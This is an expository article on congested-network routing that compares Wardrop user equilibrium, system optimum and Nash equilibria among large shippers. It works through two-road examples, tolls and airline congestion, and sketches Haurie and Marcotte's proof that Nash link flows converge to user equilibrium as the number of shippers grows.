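# Convergence of Nash equilibria to user equilibrium in a congested network as the number of shippers grows

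## Shippers, link costs and the two equilibria

In a congested network, the cost of using a link, in time or money, rises with the traffic on it. Researchers in transport, economics and telecommunications use two notions of equilibrium to describe how traffic settles on such a network. In a user equilibrium, each traveller is too small to affect link costs, takes them as given and picks the lowest-cost route. In a Nash equilibrium, a limited number of players each control a sizeable part of the traffic, and each takes into account the delay its vehicles cause one another. The two equilibria usually predict different flows. In 1985 Haurie and Marcotte proved that the difference vanishes as the same traffic is divided among more and smaller players, a result they first set out in the report *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (1983).

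Planners have long used user equilibrium to predict commuters' routes, choose which roads to widen and set tolls (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010, *Wardrop Equilibria*), and they have good algorithms for computing it. In freight and logistics, though, some players route a great deal of traffic, and their equilibrium is much harder to characterise and compute, so it helps to know when user equilibrium is a reasonable approximation to it.

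### The network

A network consists of nodes and one-way links between them. Every origin-destination pair has a demand, the amount of traffic per hour (or per day) that must travel from the origin to the destination. A route is a chain of links from the origin to the destination. The link flow X is the total traffic on all routes that use the link. The link cost t(X) is the cost per unit of traffic of crossing the link when its flow is X, and the cost of a route is the sum of its link costs. In the basic model, t is continuous, never negative and never falls as X grows, and traffic is divisible, so any fraction of a demand can take any route.

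Real instances are large. The network of Santiago de Chile has 7,636 links, some 29,000 origin-destination pairs and half a million car trips in the morning peak (Cominetti, 2020, lecture *Non-Atomic Routing Games*).

### User equilibrium and system optimum

*Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (Wardrop, 1952) starts from a flaw in how engineers evaluated planned roads. They would guess the speeds on the road and then send every vehicle by the quickest route, but speed depends on flow, so the diverted traffic changes the speeds they had assumed. Wardrop proposed two criteria for how the traffic distributes itself. The first is the user equilibrium, in which "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal" and a single vehicle would take longer on any unused route. Later authors usually require only that unused routes be no quicker. The second is the system optimum,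 which minimizes the average journey time and so, for a fixed demand, the total cost over all traffic.

Wardrop thought equal journey times were the more likely outcome in practice, since traffic should settle where no driver can save time by switching routes, and called the minimum total journey time the most efficient outcome. At this minimum, the system optimum, moving a very small amount of traffic from one used route to another must leave the total unchanged. The marginal cost of a link is the derivative of its total cost X t(X), which is t(X) + X t′(X), so the sum of the marginal costs along a route must be the same for all used routes. Wardrop worked with journey times of the form b/(1 − q/p), where q is the added flow on a route, b is the time before any flow is added and p is a constant of the route. The marginal cost is then the square of the journey time divided by b. So if one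 used route has four times the b of another, its journey time at the system optimum is twice as long, and its drivers would all like to switch.

### The cost a shipper minimises

Now let a shipper, meaning a firm that has a given amount of traffic to route, send flow x over a link whose total flow is X. The firm pays t(X) on each of its x units, so its bill is

Σ x t(X), summed over the links.

In *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing* (Shimkin, 2007), each player divides its demand among routes to minimise this sum. A Nash equilibrium is a set of routings in which each is a best reply to the others.

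To see what a shipper compares, hold everyone else's flow fixed and let x rise a little. X then rises by the same amount, and the product rule gives

d/dx [x t(X)] = t(X) + x t′(X).

The term t(X) is the extra unit's own travel time, and x t′(X) is the self-imposed cost, the total delay that this unit adds to the x units the shipper already has on the link. Suppose a firm runs 200 trucks an hour over a bridge, and one more truck slows every vehicle there by a hundredth of a minute. The self-imposed cost is two minutes, and a sensible dispatcher adds it to the crossing time before choosing the bridge. A commuter in the same queue has no other vehicles of their own to delay, so they consider only t(X).

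At a Nash equilibrium, the sum of t(X) + x t′(X) along a route is the same for all routes a given shipper uses, and no lower on the routes it does not use. At a user equilibrium, the same condition holds with t(X) alone. Shimkin assumes that t is convex and increasing, which makes each shipper's total cost convex in its own flow, so the Nash condition is sufficient as well as necessary. When a single shipper controls all the traffic, x equals X and the Nash condition is the same as the condition for the system optimum. When x is close to zero, the term x t′(X) is small, provided t′ is not huge.

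A small network from Cominetti's lecture can be used to compare all three patterns. Two origin-destination pairs, each with one unit of demand, can both use a shared link whose cost equals its total flow, t(X) = X. Each pair also has a private road with a constant cost, which is 2 for pair 1 and 1.8 for pair 2. At user equilibrium, pair 1 sends all its traffic over the shared link, which never costs more than 2, and pair 2 adds traffic until the link costs 1.8. If a separate shipper controls each pair's traffic, shipper 1 sends flow over the link until X + x reaches 2, where x is the shipper's own flow on the link, and shipper 2 does so until X + x reaches 1.8. Solving the two equations gives the middle row.

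| Pattern | Pair 1 on shared link | Pair 2 on shared link | Total on shared link | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Nash equilibrium, one shipper per pair | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.27 | 2.98 |
| System optimum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 |

In this example, the shippers' caution brings the total cost most of the way down to the optimum. This does not hold in general, since Correa and Stier-Moses cite examples with two origin-destination pairs in which a Nash equilibrium among large players has a higher total cost than the user equilibrium. Even here, the Nash flows are not a blend of the other two rows, because pair 1 uses the shared link less than in either of them.

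### User equilibrium as a minimum and as an inequality

Proofs about these equilibria rarely work with the route-by-route definition. They use one of two equivalent statements.

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955) supplied the older of these in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, a RAND report that became a Yale book in 1956. A flow is a user equilibrium exactly when it minimises

Σ ∫₀^X t(z) dz, summed over the links,

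among all flows that meet the demands. The reason is short. The derivative of the integral with respect to X is t(X), so shifting a little traffic from one route to another changes the sum by the difference between the two route costs. At a minimum no shift lowers the sum, which means that no used route costs more than an alternative. Since t never falls, the sum is convex and any flow that passes this test is a true minimum. Boyce (2013), in *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*, traces the formulation to 1952–54 and to the conditions for a constrained maximum that Kuhn and Tucker had only recently derived. The original model also let demand respond to the cost of travel. The book received eight favourable reviews, but according to Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, no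 reviewer saw how much the equilibrium formulation was worth.

The quantity being minimised is a mathematical device. For the shared link above it is X²/2, while the total cost of the traffic there is X². The device is useful because a continuous function on a closed, bounded set has a minimum, so an equilibrium exists, and because standard convex optimisation methods can find it.

The other statement is a variational inequality. A flow X is a user equilibrium exactly when

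Σ t(X)(Y − X) ≥ 0 for every feasible flow Y.

The inequality means that if every link cost is held at its equilibrium level, no rerouting of the traffic lowers the total cost, because everyone is already on a least-cost route. Smith published the condition in 1979, and Dafermos identified it in 1980 as a variational inequality, a kind of problem that mathematicians had developed for mechanics. If the cost on one link depends on the flow on another, and the dependence is not the same in both directions, there is in general no function whose minimum gives the equilibrium, but the inequality still holds.

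The inequality also gives a short proof of uniqueness, as Cominetti shows. Suppose X and X′ are both equilibria. Adding the inequality for X, with X′ as the alternative, to the inequality for X′, with X as the alternative, gives Σ (t(X) − t(X′))(X′ − X) ≥ 0. Since t never falls with flow, no term can be positive, so every term must be zero. The link costs at the two equilibria are therefore equal, and if t is strictly increasing, so are the link flows. Route flows can still differ, because different mixtures of routes can produce the same link flows.

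For this subject the great merit of the inequality is that a Nash equilibrium has one as well. Each shipper's best reply satisfies such a condition at its own marginal costs, and adding over shippers gives

Σ [t(X) + x t′(X)](y − x) ≥ 0, summed over shippers and links,

for every way y in which the shippers might reroute their own loads. Delete x t′(X), add up the shippers' flows, and what remains is the condition for user equilibrium. A minimisation problem would not serve as well for the comparison, because for large shippers on a general network Correa and Stier-Moses knew of no equivalent convex problem.

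### Atomic, atomistic and other traps

"Atomic" and "atomistic" look alike but have nearly opposite meanings. An atomic player, such as a shipper in the sense used here, is large enough to affect link costs. The word comes from measure theory, where an atom is a point that carries weight of its own. An atomistic player is one of very many, each too small to affect link costs, as in the economists' "atomistic competition". The traffic in a user equilibrium is atomistic, though many authors say "nonatomic" instead.

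The word "user" is also ambiguous. Boyce and colleagues credit Dafermos and Sparrow, in 1969, with the terms "user-optimized" and "system-optimizing" for Wardrop's two criteria. In that usage, a user is a driver of negligible size, but the users in Shimkin's "finite-user" model are large players, whose behaviour departs from user equilibrium.

A haulage company can put 60 trucks on one road and 40 on another, so its load is approximately divisible, but a driver has a single indivisible car that must take one route. A game among individual drivers is therefore a third model, which Rosenthal studied in 1973, and its equilibria may differ from those of companies that split their loads.

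### Why the limit needed a proof

The two equilibria were already known to be related. Charnes and Cooper noted the connection to Nash's work in papers of 1958 and 1961, and a user equilibrium looks like a Nash equilibrium among players of size zero. This resemblance left open what happens as players of positive size become smaller.

Devarajan (1981), in *A note of network equilibrium and noncooperative games*, extended Rosenthal's result from discrete to continuous flows and proved, without taking a limit, that a user equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game with a continuum of pure strategies. However, the players in this game are origin-destination pairs, and the payoffs differ from those in Rosenthal's game among motorists.

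For a pair with a large flow to behave as if it had none, its objective must leave out the self-imposed cost. Beckmann's integral taken over the pair's own flow, ∫₀^x t(z + F) dz, where F is the flow of the other pairs on the link, does this because its derivative is t(X), without the extra term. Shimkin mentions a similar device, in which a whole class of tiny users becomes a single atomic player with a suitably chosen cost function. In the example above, pair 2 sends 0.8 units over the shared link at a cost of 1.8 each and pays 1.44, while the integral is 1.12, an amount that no company has on its books. The identity is elegant and useful for computation, but it gives no information about firms that minimise what they actually pay.

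For those firms, the shrinking of x t′(X) is a good reason to expect convergence, but it does not prove it. Each shipper's flow must go to zero, which will not happen if new shippers enter while one large firm keeps its share. The slope t′ must not grow fast enough to offset the decline in x. A small change in the equilibrium conditions also must not produce a large change in the equilibrium itself. This is harder to guarantee when there are several Nash equilibria, as can happen with large shippers.

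### What "converge" can mean

In the strictest sense, convergence means that the total flow on every link at the Nash equilibrium approaches the flow at user equilibrium. In the example, replacing each shipper with ten equal ones, each with a tenth of the original shipper's demand, raises the flow on the shared link from 1.27 to 1.73, compared with 1.8 at user equilibrium. Haurie and Marcotte's theorem is of this type, since it concerns the vector of total link flows and not the routes taken by a particular shipper's goods.

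Costs can converge even when flows do not. If two parallel roads both cost 1 regardless of traffic, every split of the traffic is both a user equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium for any number of shippers. The flows therefore need not converge as the number of shippers grows, although a trip always costs 1. Flows cannot fail to converge in this way when link costs strictly increase with traffic. In the two-pair example, the average cost of pair 2's traffic rises from 1.52 with one shipper to 1.75 with ten, again approaching 1.8.

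One can also start from the user equilibrium and give each shipper its part of that flow as a plan. These plans form an approximate equilibrium if no shipper can save more than a small stated amount by deviating alone. With one shipper per pair, each has a cost of 1.8 and could save 0.16. With ten per pair, the shippers of pair 1 can save nothing, and those of pair 2 can each save 0.0016 on a cost of 0.18. Approximate equilibrium is often the easiest property to establish, because it does not require knowing the Nash equilibrium. But where link costs barely rise with traffic, the plans can leave every shipper with almost nothing to gain and still be far, in flows, from any Nash equilibrium.

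## Two roads shared by N equal shippers

The smallest networks in which the two equilibria differ have one origin, one destination and two roads between them. In both networks below, the total demand is 1, and each of the N shippers has 1/N of it to divide between the roads as it likes. Both networks are simple enough that the Nash equilibrium can be written as a formula in N.

### Network A: one road that fills up

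In network A, the cost of road 1 equals its flow, X, and the cost of road 2 is always 1. Routing theorists call this Pigou's network, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 described carts that could take either of two roads but gave no numbers. According to *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013), the carts illustrated a claim that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much. Frank Knight rebutted the claim in 1924, Pigou dropped the example from later editions of his book, and transport economists revived it in the 1950s.

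All commuters take road 1, because it never costs more than 1. The user equilibrium is therefore X = 1, with a total cost of 1 and no traffic on road 2.

Now let a shipper send x over road 1 and the rest of its load over road 2. Its bill is

x X + (1/N − x).

Moving one more unit from road 2 to road 1 adds X + x to the bill and takes away 1. The shipper stops when X + x = 1, which means that x = 1 − X. This is the same for every shipper, so adding over all N gives X = N(1 − X), or

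X = N/(N + 1).

Each shipper sends 1/(N + 1) over road 1, which is feasible because it is less than the shipper's load of 1/N. Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025) prove in *When Competition Helps* that the equilibrium on this network is unique. Their players are companies that route fleets of autonomous cars, but the mathematics is the same.

The total cost is X² on road 1 plus 1 − X on road 2, which equals 1 − X(1 − X). Substituting for X gives

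total cost = 1 − N/(N + 1)².

| Shippers N | Flow on road 1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| User equilibrium | 1 | 1 |

A single shipper splits its traffic evenly between the two roads, which is the system optimum. Adding a second shipper closes a third of the gap to the user equilibrium in flow but only a ninth of the gap in total cost, because total cost is flat near its minimum. As N grows further, both gaps shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N.

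With ten shippers, each still sends one truck in eleven over road 2, where the travel cost is a tenth higher than on road 1. A commuter would take road 1, but a shipper keeps those trucks on road 2 because moving them would slow its other trucks on road 1.

### Network B: two roads that fill up

In network B, road 1 costs x₁ and road 2 costs x₂ + 1/2, where x₁ and x₂ are the flows and x₁ + x₂ = 1. At user equilibrium the two costs are equal, so x₁ = 0.75 and both roads cost 0.75.

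For the shippers, Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993), in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, supply two useful facts about parallel links whose marginal costs rise with flow. There is only one Nash equilibrium, and in it shippers with equal loads split them in the same way. Each shipper therefore has x₁/N on road 1 and x₂/N on road 2. It is content when the marginal costs are equal:

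x₁ + x₁/N = x₂ + 1/2 + x₂/N.

Collecting terms gives x₁ − x₂ = N/(2(N + 1)), and since the flows add up to 1,

x₁ = 1/2 + N/(4(N + 1)).

This is 0.625 for one shipper, 0.667 for two, 0.727 for ten and 0.748 for a hundred. The distance from the user equilibrium is 1/(4(N + 1)), a quarter of the distance on network A. The total cost is 3/4 − N/(8(N + 1)²), which rises from 0.719 for one shipper toward 0.75 as N grows.

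The gap is smaller on network B because both roads have a self-imposed cost, x₁/N on road 1 and x₂/N on road 2, and only the difference between these costs affects the choice of road. On network A only road 1 has a self-imposed cost. If the constant 1/2 in network B is replaced by any c between 0 and 1, the gap becomes c/(2(N + 1)). At c = 0 the roads are identical and the self-imposed costs cancel, so the Nash equilibrium coincides with the user equilibrium even for a single shipper. The accuracy of user equilibrium as an approximation therefore depends on both the number of shippers and how differently the roads respond to traffic.

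### Each shipper counts its own share of the delay

When N equal shippers split their loads alike, each has X/N on a link, so its self-imposed cost is X t′(X)/N. That is one Nth of the delay that an extra unit causes to all the traffic there. The resulting flow is the one that commuters would produce if every link cost

t(X) + X t′(X)/N.

When a shipper adds traffic to a road, economists say that it internalises the delay this causes to its own traffic. The rest of the added delay falls on the other shippers, and their share approaches 100% as N grows.

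Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, turn the same observation into a minimisation problem for any network on which N equal shippers share an origin and a destination. The equilibrium flow minimises

(total cost) + (N − 1) × (Beckmann's integral),

where Beckmann's integral is the sum that user equilibrium minimises. On network A this expression is X² + (1 − X) + (N − 1)[X²/2 + (1 − X)]. Its derivative is (N + 1)X − N, which is zero at N/(N + 1), as before. Dividing the expression by N does not change where the minimum lies, and it leaves total cost with a weight of 1/N and Beckmann's integral with a weight of (N − 1)/N. One shipper therefore minimises total cost, and a very large number of them come close to minimising the integral.

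Internalisation also determines the toll a planner should charge. The standard advice is to charge each vehicle for all the delay it causes, which at the optimum of network A is 1/2. But N equal shippers already count one Nth of that delay, so the correct toll is (1 − 1/N)/2. For two shippers it is 1/4. If the planner charges them the commuters' toll of 1/2, they cut the flow on road 1 from 2/3 to 1/3. The total cost is then 0.778, the same as without a toll, because the flow on road 1 is now as far below the optimum as it was above it before.

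Airport economists have long debated this correction. Brueckner (2002), in *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power*, showed that a monopoly airline takes into account all the congestion it causes, while competing airlines count only the delay to their own flights. For two equal airlines, the right toll is half the cost of the congestion that an extra flight causes.

It is less clear whether airlines behave this way. Brueckner reviews the evidence in *The Economics of Airport Congestion*. Two statistical studies found that, for a given number of flights, delays are lower at airports with a dominant carrier, as internalisation predicts. Joseph Daniel and Katherine Harback instead compared hourly schedules at hub airports with a simulation, and found flights too bunched for the hub airline to be taking its own delays into account. They attributed this to the small airlines at the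 same airport, which take congestion as given. *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports?* (Brueckner and Van Dender, 2008) derived both results from a single model, so the dispute is largely about which assumption fits a given airport. If Daniel and Harback are right, user equilibrium may describe some markets with a large player better than the player's size would suggest.

### If everyone else follows the user equilibrium

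How much would a single shipper gain by abandoning the user equilibrium while all the others kept to it?

On network A the user equilibrium puts all traffic on road 1, so each shipper pays 1/N. Suppose that one of them keeps only x on road 1 and moves the rest to road 2, while the others stay where they are. The flow on road 1 is then 1 − 1/N + x, and the shipper's bill is

x(1 − 1/N + x) + (1/N − x) = 1/N − x/N + x².

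This is lowest at x = 1/(2N), half the load, where the bill is 1/N − 1/(4N²). So the gain from deviating is

1/(4N²), a fraction 1/(4N) of the shipper's cost.

The gain is small because the half of the firm's traffic that moves still costs 1 per unit. The half that stays is only 1/(2N) units, and it saves 1/(2N) per unit because road 1 now carries that much less traffic. The gain is 2.5 per cent of the firm's bill with ten shippers and 0.25 per cent with a hundred. A firm might not bother to reroute, particularly if it has to pay someone to work out the new routing.

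User equilibrium is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the game with N shippers, and the approximation improves as N grows. The same calculation on network B gives a gain of 1/(32N²), which is 1/(24N) of the shipper's cost. In both cases, a shipper can change link costs only by an amount of order 1/N, and it benefits from the change only on its own load, which is also of order 1/N, so the gain is of order 1/N². The idea extends beyond roads. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) contains a proof for games in which a player's cost depends on the others only through their average behaviour and varies continuously with that average.

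The gain is what one shipper could save alone, so it is a poor guide to what shippers save when they all adjust. When one of ten shippers on network A moves half its load, it saves 0.0025, while the other nine save 0.045 between them, eighteen times as much. At the Nash equilibrium, where all ten hold some traffic back, each shipper's cost is 8.3 per cent lower than at user equilibrium, although none could have cut its cost by more than 2.5 per cent by acting alone.

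This kind of discrepancy can be larger in longer networks. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, study drivers who accept any route that is at most a fraction ε slower than the fastest one. The N-shipper equilibrium on network A satisfies this condition with ε = 1/N, since road 2 costs 1 and road 1 costs N/(N + 1), and it has the lowest total cost of any flow that does. On this network, a small tolerance can reduce total cost only by an amount of order ε.

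Cheng and Jiang then place ten copies of the network end to end and send each driver over exactly one of the ten roads with constant travel time. Every route used is about 1 per cent slower than the fastest, yet travel times are 9 per cent lower than at user equilibrium. Nine equal shippers would produce exactly these link flows, because in every copy they would put nine tenths of their trucks on the road that slows with traffic. A planner who only compared each truck's travel time with that of the fastest route would conclude that user equilibrium described these shippers almost perfectly, and would overestimate their travel times by about a tenth.

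### More shippers, higher total cost

The table for network A shows that total cost rises from 0.75 with a monopoly towards 1 as the traffic is split among more competing firms.

Cominetti and colleagues prove that total cost never falls as the number of equal shippers grows, on any network where they share an origin and a destination, and the argument takes only a few lines. Write C for total cost and B for Beckmann's integral. Let y be the equilibrium flow with N shippers and z the flow with a larger number M. Since each flow minimises its own mixture,

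C(y) + (N − 1)B(y) ≤ C(z) + (N − 1)B(z),

C(z) + (M − 1)B(z) ≤ C(y) + (M − 1)B(y).

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (M − N)B(z) ≤ (M − N)B(y), so B(z) ≤ B(y). The first line then gives C(y) ≤ C(z). Letting M → ∞ shows that the cost with any number of equal shippers is at most the cost at user equilibrium.

Cominetti and colleagues also found that, when link costs are straight lines, the total cost with N equal shippers is at worst 4N²/((N + 1)(3N − 1)) times the optimum. This ratio is 1.07 for two shippers and 1.25 for ten, and it approaches 4/3, the known worst case for user equilibrium with such costs. Network A reaches 4/3 only in the limit as N grows. Two shippers reach their worst case of 1.07 if road 1 costs 2X/3 instead of X. They then send everything over road 1, just as commuters would, so the Nash equilibrium matches the user equilibrium exactly from N = 2 onwards.

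Shippers may not want to merge even when a merger would lower the total cost. If two of three equal shippers on network A merged, the total cost would fall from 0.813 to 0.778, but the merged firm's cost would be 0.556, more than the two shippers' combined cost of 0.542 before the merger. The third shipper would get all the benefit by sending its whole load over the emptier road 1. A regulator should not necessarily welcome mergers either. Both networks have a fixed demand, so a firm with market power cannot raise its prices and drive customers away. Brueckner points out that once demand responds to fares, airlines with market power already schedule fewer flights, and it becomes unclear whether there are too many flights or too few.

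Knight proposed a different remedy, private ownership of the road. Suppose commuters use network A, and a firm owns road 1 and charges a toll p. Commuters take the road until X + p = 1, so the owner collects X(1 − X). This is largest at X = 1/2, so the profit-maximising toll produces the system optimum. The commuters are no better off, since each still bears a total cost of 1, including any toll, and the owner keeps the whole saving.

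Geffner and colleagues show that competition can even help when the game is repeated every day. Their planners each start with the optimal even split on Pigou's network, and if one of them puts too many cars on road 1, the others route selfishly for several days. A single planner cannot sustain the even split, because the passengers it assigns to road 2 face a cost of 1 and can see that road 1 costs 1/2, so they take over the driving and switch. With several planners, the prospect of a more crowded road 1 deters passengers from switching. The optimum costs 3/4 on average, so this threat can work only if road 1 costs more than 3/4 when the planners route selfishly.

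By their theorem, if the one-day equilibrium flow on road 1 is above 3/4, there is a strategy that leads to the optimum and never requires a punishment that hurts all the planners at once. Neither passengers nor planners gain by deviating from it if they care enough about the future. Below 3/4, no such strategy exists. With N equal planners the flow is N/(N + 1), so two planners are too few, three are exactly on the borderline, and four are enough.

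## Haurie and Marcotte's theorem for a general network

On two roads, the distance between the Nash equilibrium and the user equilibrium is a simple formula in N. A freight network has thousands of links and many origin-destination pairs whose shippers share bridges, and its equilibria generally can't be written as formulas. Alain Haurie and Patrice Marcotte proved, without computing either equilibrium, that the distance still goes to zero as N grows.

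*On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* appeared in August 1983 as a report of GERAD, a Montreal research centre, and in 1985 in the journal *Networks*. The players in its model sell goods as well as move them. Each belongs to an origin-destination pair and faces a demand function at the destination, so it decides how much to send as well as which routes to use. The title includes "Cournot" because firms in Antoine-Augustin Cournot's 1838 model also choose quantities, and the price is the one at which customers buy everything on offer.

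Haurie and Marcotte give conditions under which this game has a Nash equilibrium, and conditions under which it has only one. They also show that as the number of players grows, the total flow on each link approaches its value at a user equilibrium.

### The model and its copies

Suppose, to keep the notation light, that each origin-destination pair has a market of its own, where the price P(Q) falls as the total quantity Q delivered there rises. A shipper that sends q units in all, with x of them on a given link, earns

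q P(Q) − Σ x t(X), summed over the links.

This firm has market power both in the product market, where its shipments lower the price, and on the roads, which they slow. We can treat both effects as congestion by modeling the sale as an extra link at the end of every route, with cost −P(Q). This cost is negative because the firm receives money there, and it rises with flow because the price falls. The link's self-imposed cost is −q P′(Q), the revenue the firm loses on its other sales when one more unit lowers the price.

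The firm's choice of quantity can be treated as a choice of route in the same way. The pair's maximum load is the quantity at which the price reaches zero, and a free link carries the goods that are not shipped. Each shipper then divides a fixed load among routes at the lowest cost, as in the model without prices, so a proof for fixed loads also covers the model with demand functions.

The theorem concerns a sequence of games. The first game has finitely many shippers, and shipper i has load dᵢ. In the Nth game, N identical copies replace shipper i, each with the same origin and destination as the original and a load of dᵢ/N. The network, link cost functions and demand functions stay the same. For example, a firm routing 200 trucks an hour becomes two firms with 100 each when N = 2 and four with 50 each when N = 4, so the total stays at 200. If each copy kept the full load, traffic would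 grow N-fold and there would be no fixed user equilibrium for the flows to approach.

### The proof

Haurie and Marcotte described both equilibria by variational inequalities and showed that the inequality for the Nash equilibrium turns into the one for the user equilibrium as the number of shippers grows. The steps below are close to those in Wan's (2012) *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, which gives a proof of this type for parallel roads. The argument also works for any network in which no route uses a link twice.

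Take one copy, with flow x on each link. At a Nash equilibrium, every other way y of routing its load satisfies

Σ [t(X) + x t′(X)](y − x) ≥ 0, summed over the links.

Now take two copies of the same shipper, a and b. They have the same load to carry between the same two places, so each could adopt the other's routing. Put b's flows into a's inequality as the alternative, put a's flows into b's, and add the two lines. The terms in t(X) cancel, which leaves

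−Σ t′(X)(x_a − x_b)² ≥ 0.

Since t′ is never negative, every term must be zero. The copies therefore carry equal flows on every link where t′ is positive at the equilibrium. Where t′ is zero, their flows may differ, but the self-imposed cost is zero for both.

So all N copies of shipper i face the same self-imposed cost on a link, xᵢ t′(X)/N, where xᵢ is the flow of the N copies together. Let yᵢ be any routing of the whole load dᵢ, and offer each copy one Nth of it as the alternative. Adding the N inequalities gives

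Σ [t(X) + xᵢ t′(X)/N](yᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0.

This is the original shipper's condition with the self-imposed cost divided by N, as in the two-road case. Altman, Combes and colleagues reach the same condition on a general network by a slightly different argument in *Routing Games in the many players regime*.

Adding over all the original shippers and moving the self-imposed costs to the right-hand side gives

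Σ t(X)(Y − X) ≥ −(1/N) Σ t′(X) xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ),

where Y is the total of the flows yᵢ, the left sum runs over links, and the right sum runs over links and original shippers. The product xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) is largest when xᵢ is half of yᵢ, so it is never more than dᵢ²/4. Let M be the steepest slope that any link cost reaches while the link carries no more than the total load, and let L be the number of links whose cost depends on flow. Then

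Σ t(X)(Y − X) ≥ −K/N, with K = LM Σ dᵢ²/4.

Without the term −K/N, this would be the condition for user equilibrium.

The shortfall is the amount that the traffic would save if link costs stayed where they are and every load moved to its cheapest route. As Correa and Stier-Moses describe, programs that compute user equilibria stop when a measure of this kind, the traffic's deviation from the shortest paths, falls below a threshold. Such a program would therefore accept the Nash flow of many small shippers as a user equilibrium, if the threshold were not too strict. In the earlier example with two pairs and a shared link, K is 0.5, so with ten shippers per pair the saving can be at most 0.05. The actual saving is 0.02, on a total cost of 3.47.

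As N grows, the number of variables needed to describe the individual shippers' flows changes, but the total link flows always belong to the same set, the flows that carry the loads dᵢ over the network. This is one reason why the theorem is about total flows. The set is closed, and it is bounded because no link can carry more than the total load. Any sequence in the set therefore has a subsequence that converges to a point X* of the set.

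Fix any feasible flow Y. Along the subsequence, t(X) approaches t(X*) because the link costs are continuous, and K/N approaches zero. In the limit,

Σ t(X*)(Y − X*) ≥ 0.

Since Y could have been any feasible flow, X* is a user equilibrium.

So far, we have shown only that subsequences converge, and their limits might differ. If every link cost is strictly increasing, the user equilibrium link flows are unique, so all convergent subsequences have the same limit. The whole sequence must then converge to it. Otherwise, infinitely many of the flows would stay at least some fixed distance from that limit, and a subsequence of them would converge to a different limit.

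The argument works for any Nash equilibrium at each N, so the equilibrium need not be unique. Jacquot and Wan (2018) make the same point about their own version of the theorem in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*. According to Altman and colleagues, the 1985 proof assumed diagonal strict convexity, a demanding condition that ensures a unique Nash equilibrium, but none of the steps above uses this condition.

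### Market power over price and over congestion

The following example has demand that responds to price. A single road joins the origin to the destination and costs Q per unit when the total flow is Q. The goods sell for 2 − Q per unit, and N equal shippers serve the market. A shipper that sends q earns

q(2 − Q) − qQ = q(2 − 2Q).

One more unit brings in the margin 2 − 2Q and takes 2q off the shipper's earnings on its other units. The shipper stops when q = 1 − Q. Every shipper therefore sends the same amount, and adding over all N gives Q = N(1 − Q), or

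Q = N/(N + 1).

Correa and Stier-Moses define a user equilibrium with elastic demand as a flow in which all traffic takes the lowest-cost routes and the demand for each pair is the amount customers want at that cost. Here the price equals the link cost, so 2 − Q = Q and Q = 1. The total flow with N shippers approaches 1 as N grows.

| Shippers N | Quantity Q | Price | Link cost | Margin | Surplus |
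|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.091 | 0.909 | 0.182 | 0.579 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.010 | 0.990 | 0.020 | 0.510 |
| User equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The margin is 2q, or 2/(N + 1). Half of it is the revenue the shipper would lose on its own sales if it sent another unit and the price fell. The other half is the delay the extra unit would cause to its own goods. Both parts are proportional to the shipper's own quantity, so they shrink together. If the price falls by b per unit and the link cost rises by a, the parts are bq and aq.

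The example is equivalent to a Cournot market, because the profit q(2 − 2Q) is what a Cournot firm without costs would earn if the price were 2 − 2Q. In Cournot's model with a straight-line demand curve and a constant unit cost, N equal firms sell N/(N + 1) of the competitive quantity, the same fraction as in the example. Network A from the previous section is the case in which the price is fixed at 1 and all of the market power is over congestion. The fraction is the same however the combined slope is divided between the price and the road cost.

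The division does matter for efficiency. The last column of the table gives the surplus, which is what the goods are worth to customers minus the total cost of moving them, or 2Q − 3Q²/2. It is highest at Q = 2/3, which is what two shippers send. Their power over the price leads them to ship too little, the delay they impose on each other leads them to ship too much, and with these numbers the two errors cancel. A monopolist ships too little, and three or more shippers send too much. For general slopes, the surplus is highest with 1 + b/a equal shippers, so the best number of shippers rises as the demand curve gets steeper relative to the congestion curve. When the price is fixed, this number is one, which agrees with the result for network A.

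This bears on Brueckner's warning that an airport with a few large airlines may have too many flights or too few. The convergence theorem doesn't help determine which, because it gives only the limit of the flow as the number of shippers grows, and in this example the flow passes the best point before reaching that limit.

### Shippers of unequal size

Equal copies make for a clean theorem, but freight markets have large and small firms. Cominetti (2020), in *Large Routing Games*, states a version for unequal shippers on a general network. He takes any sequence of games with continuously differentiable link costs that satisfies three conditions:

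- the number of shippers grows without limit;
- the largest load of any shipper tends to zero;
- the total demand of each origin-destination pair converges to some value.

Then the total flows stay bounded, and every limit of a subsequence is a user equilibrium for the limiting demands. If the link costs are strictly increasing, the link flows themselves converge. Cominetti remarks that the statement "seems to be new... though expected", since earlier proofs typically gave every player the same amount of traffic. Wan had already allowed players of unequal size on parallel roads in 2012.

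The proof changes little. Skip the comparison of copies, and add the shippers' inequalities directly, with each shipper's alternative y equal to its share of the flow Y. A shipper with load d now contributes at most M d²/4 to the shortfall on each link, so that

Σ t(X)(Y − X) ≥ −(LM/4) Σ d²,

where the last sum runs over all the shippers in the current game. The sum of squared loads is at most the largest load times the total load, so it vanishes when the largest load does. After that, the argument about subsequences goes through as before.

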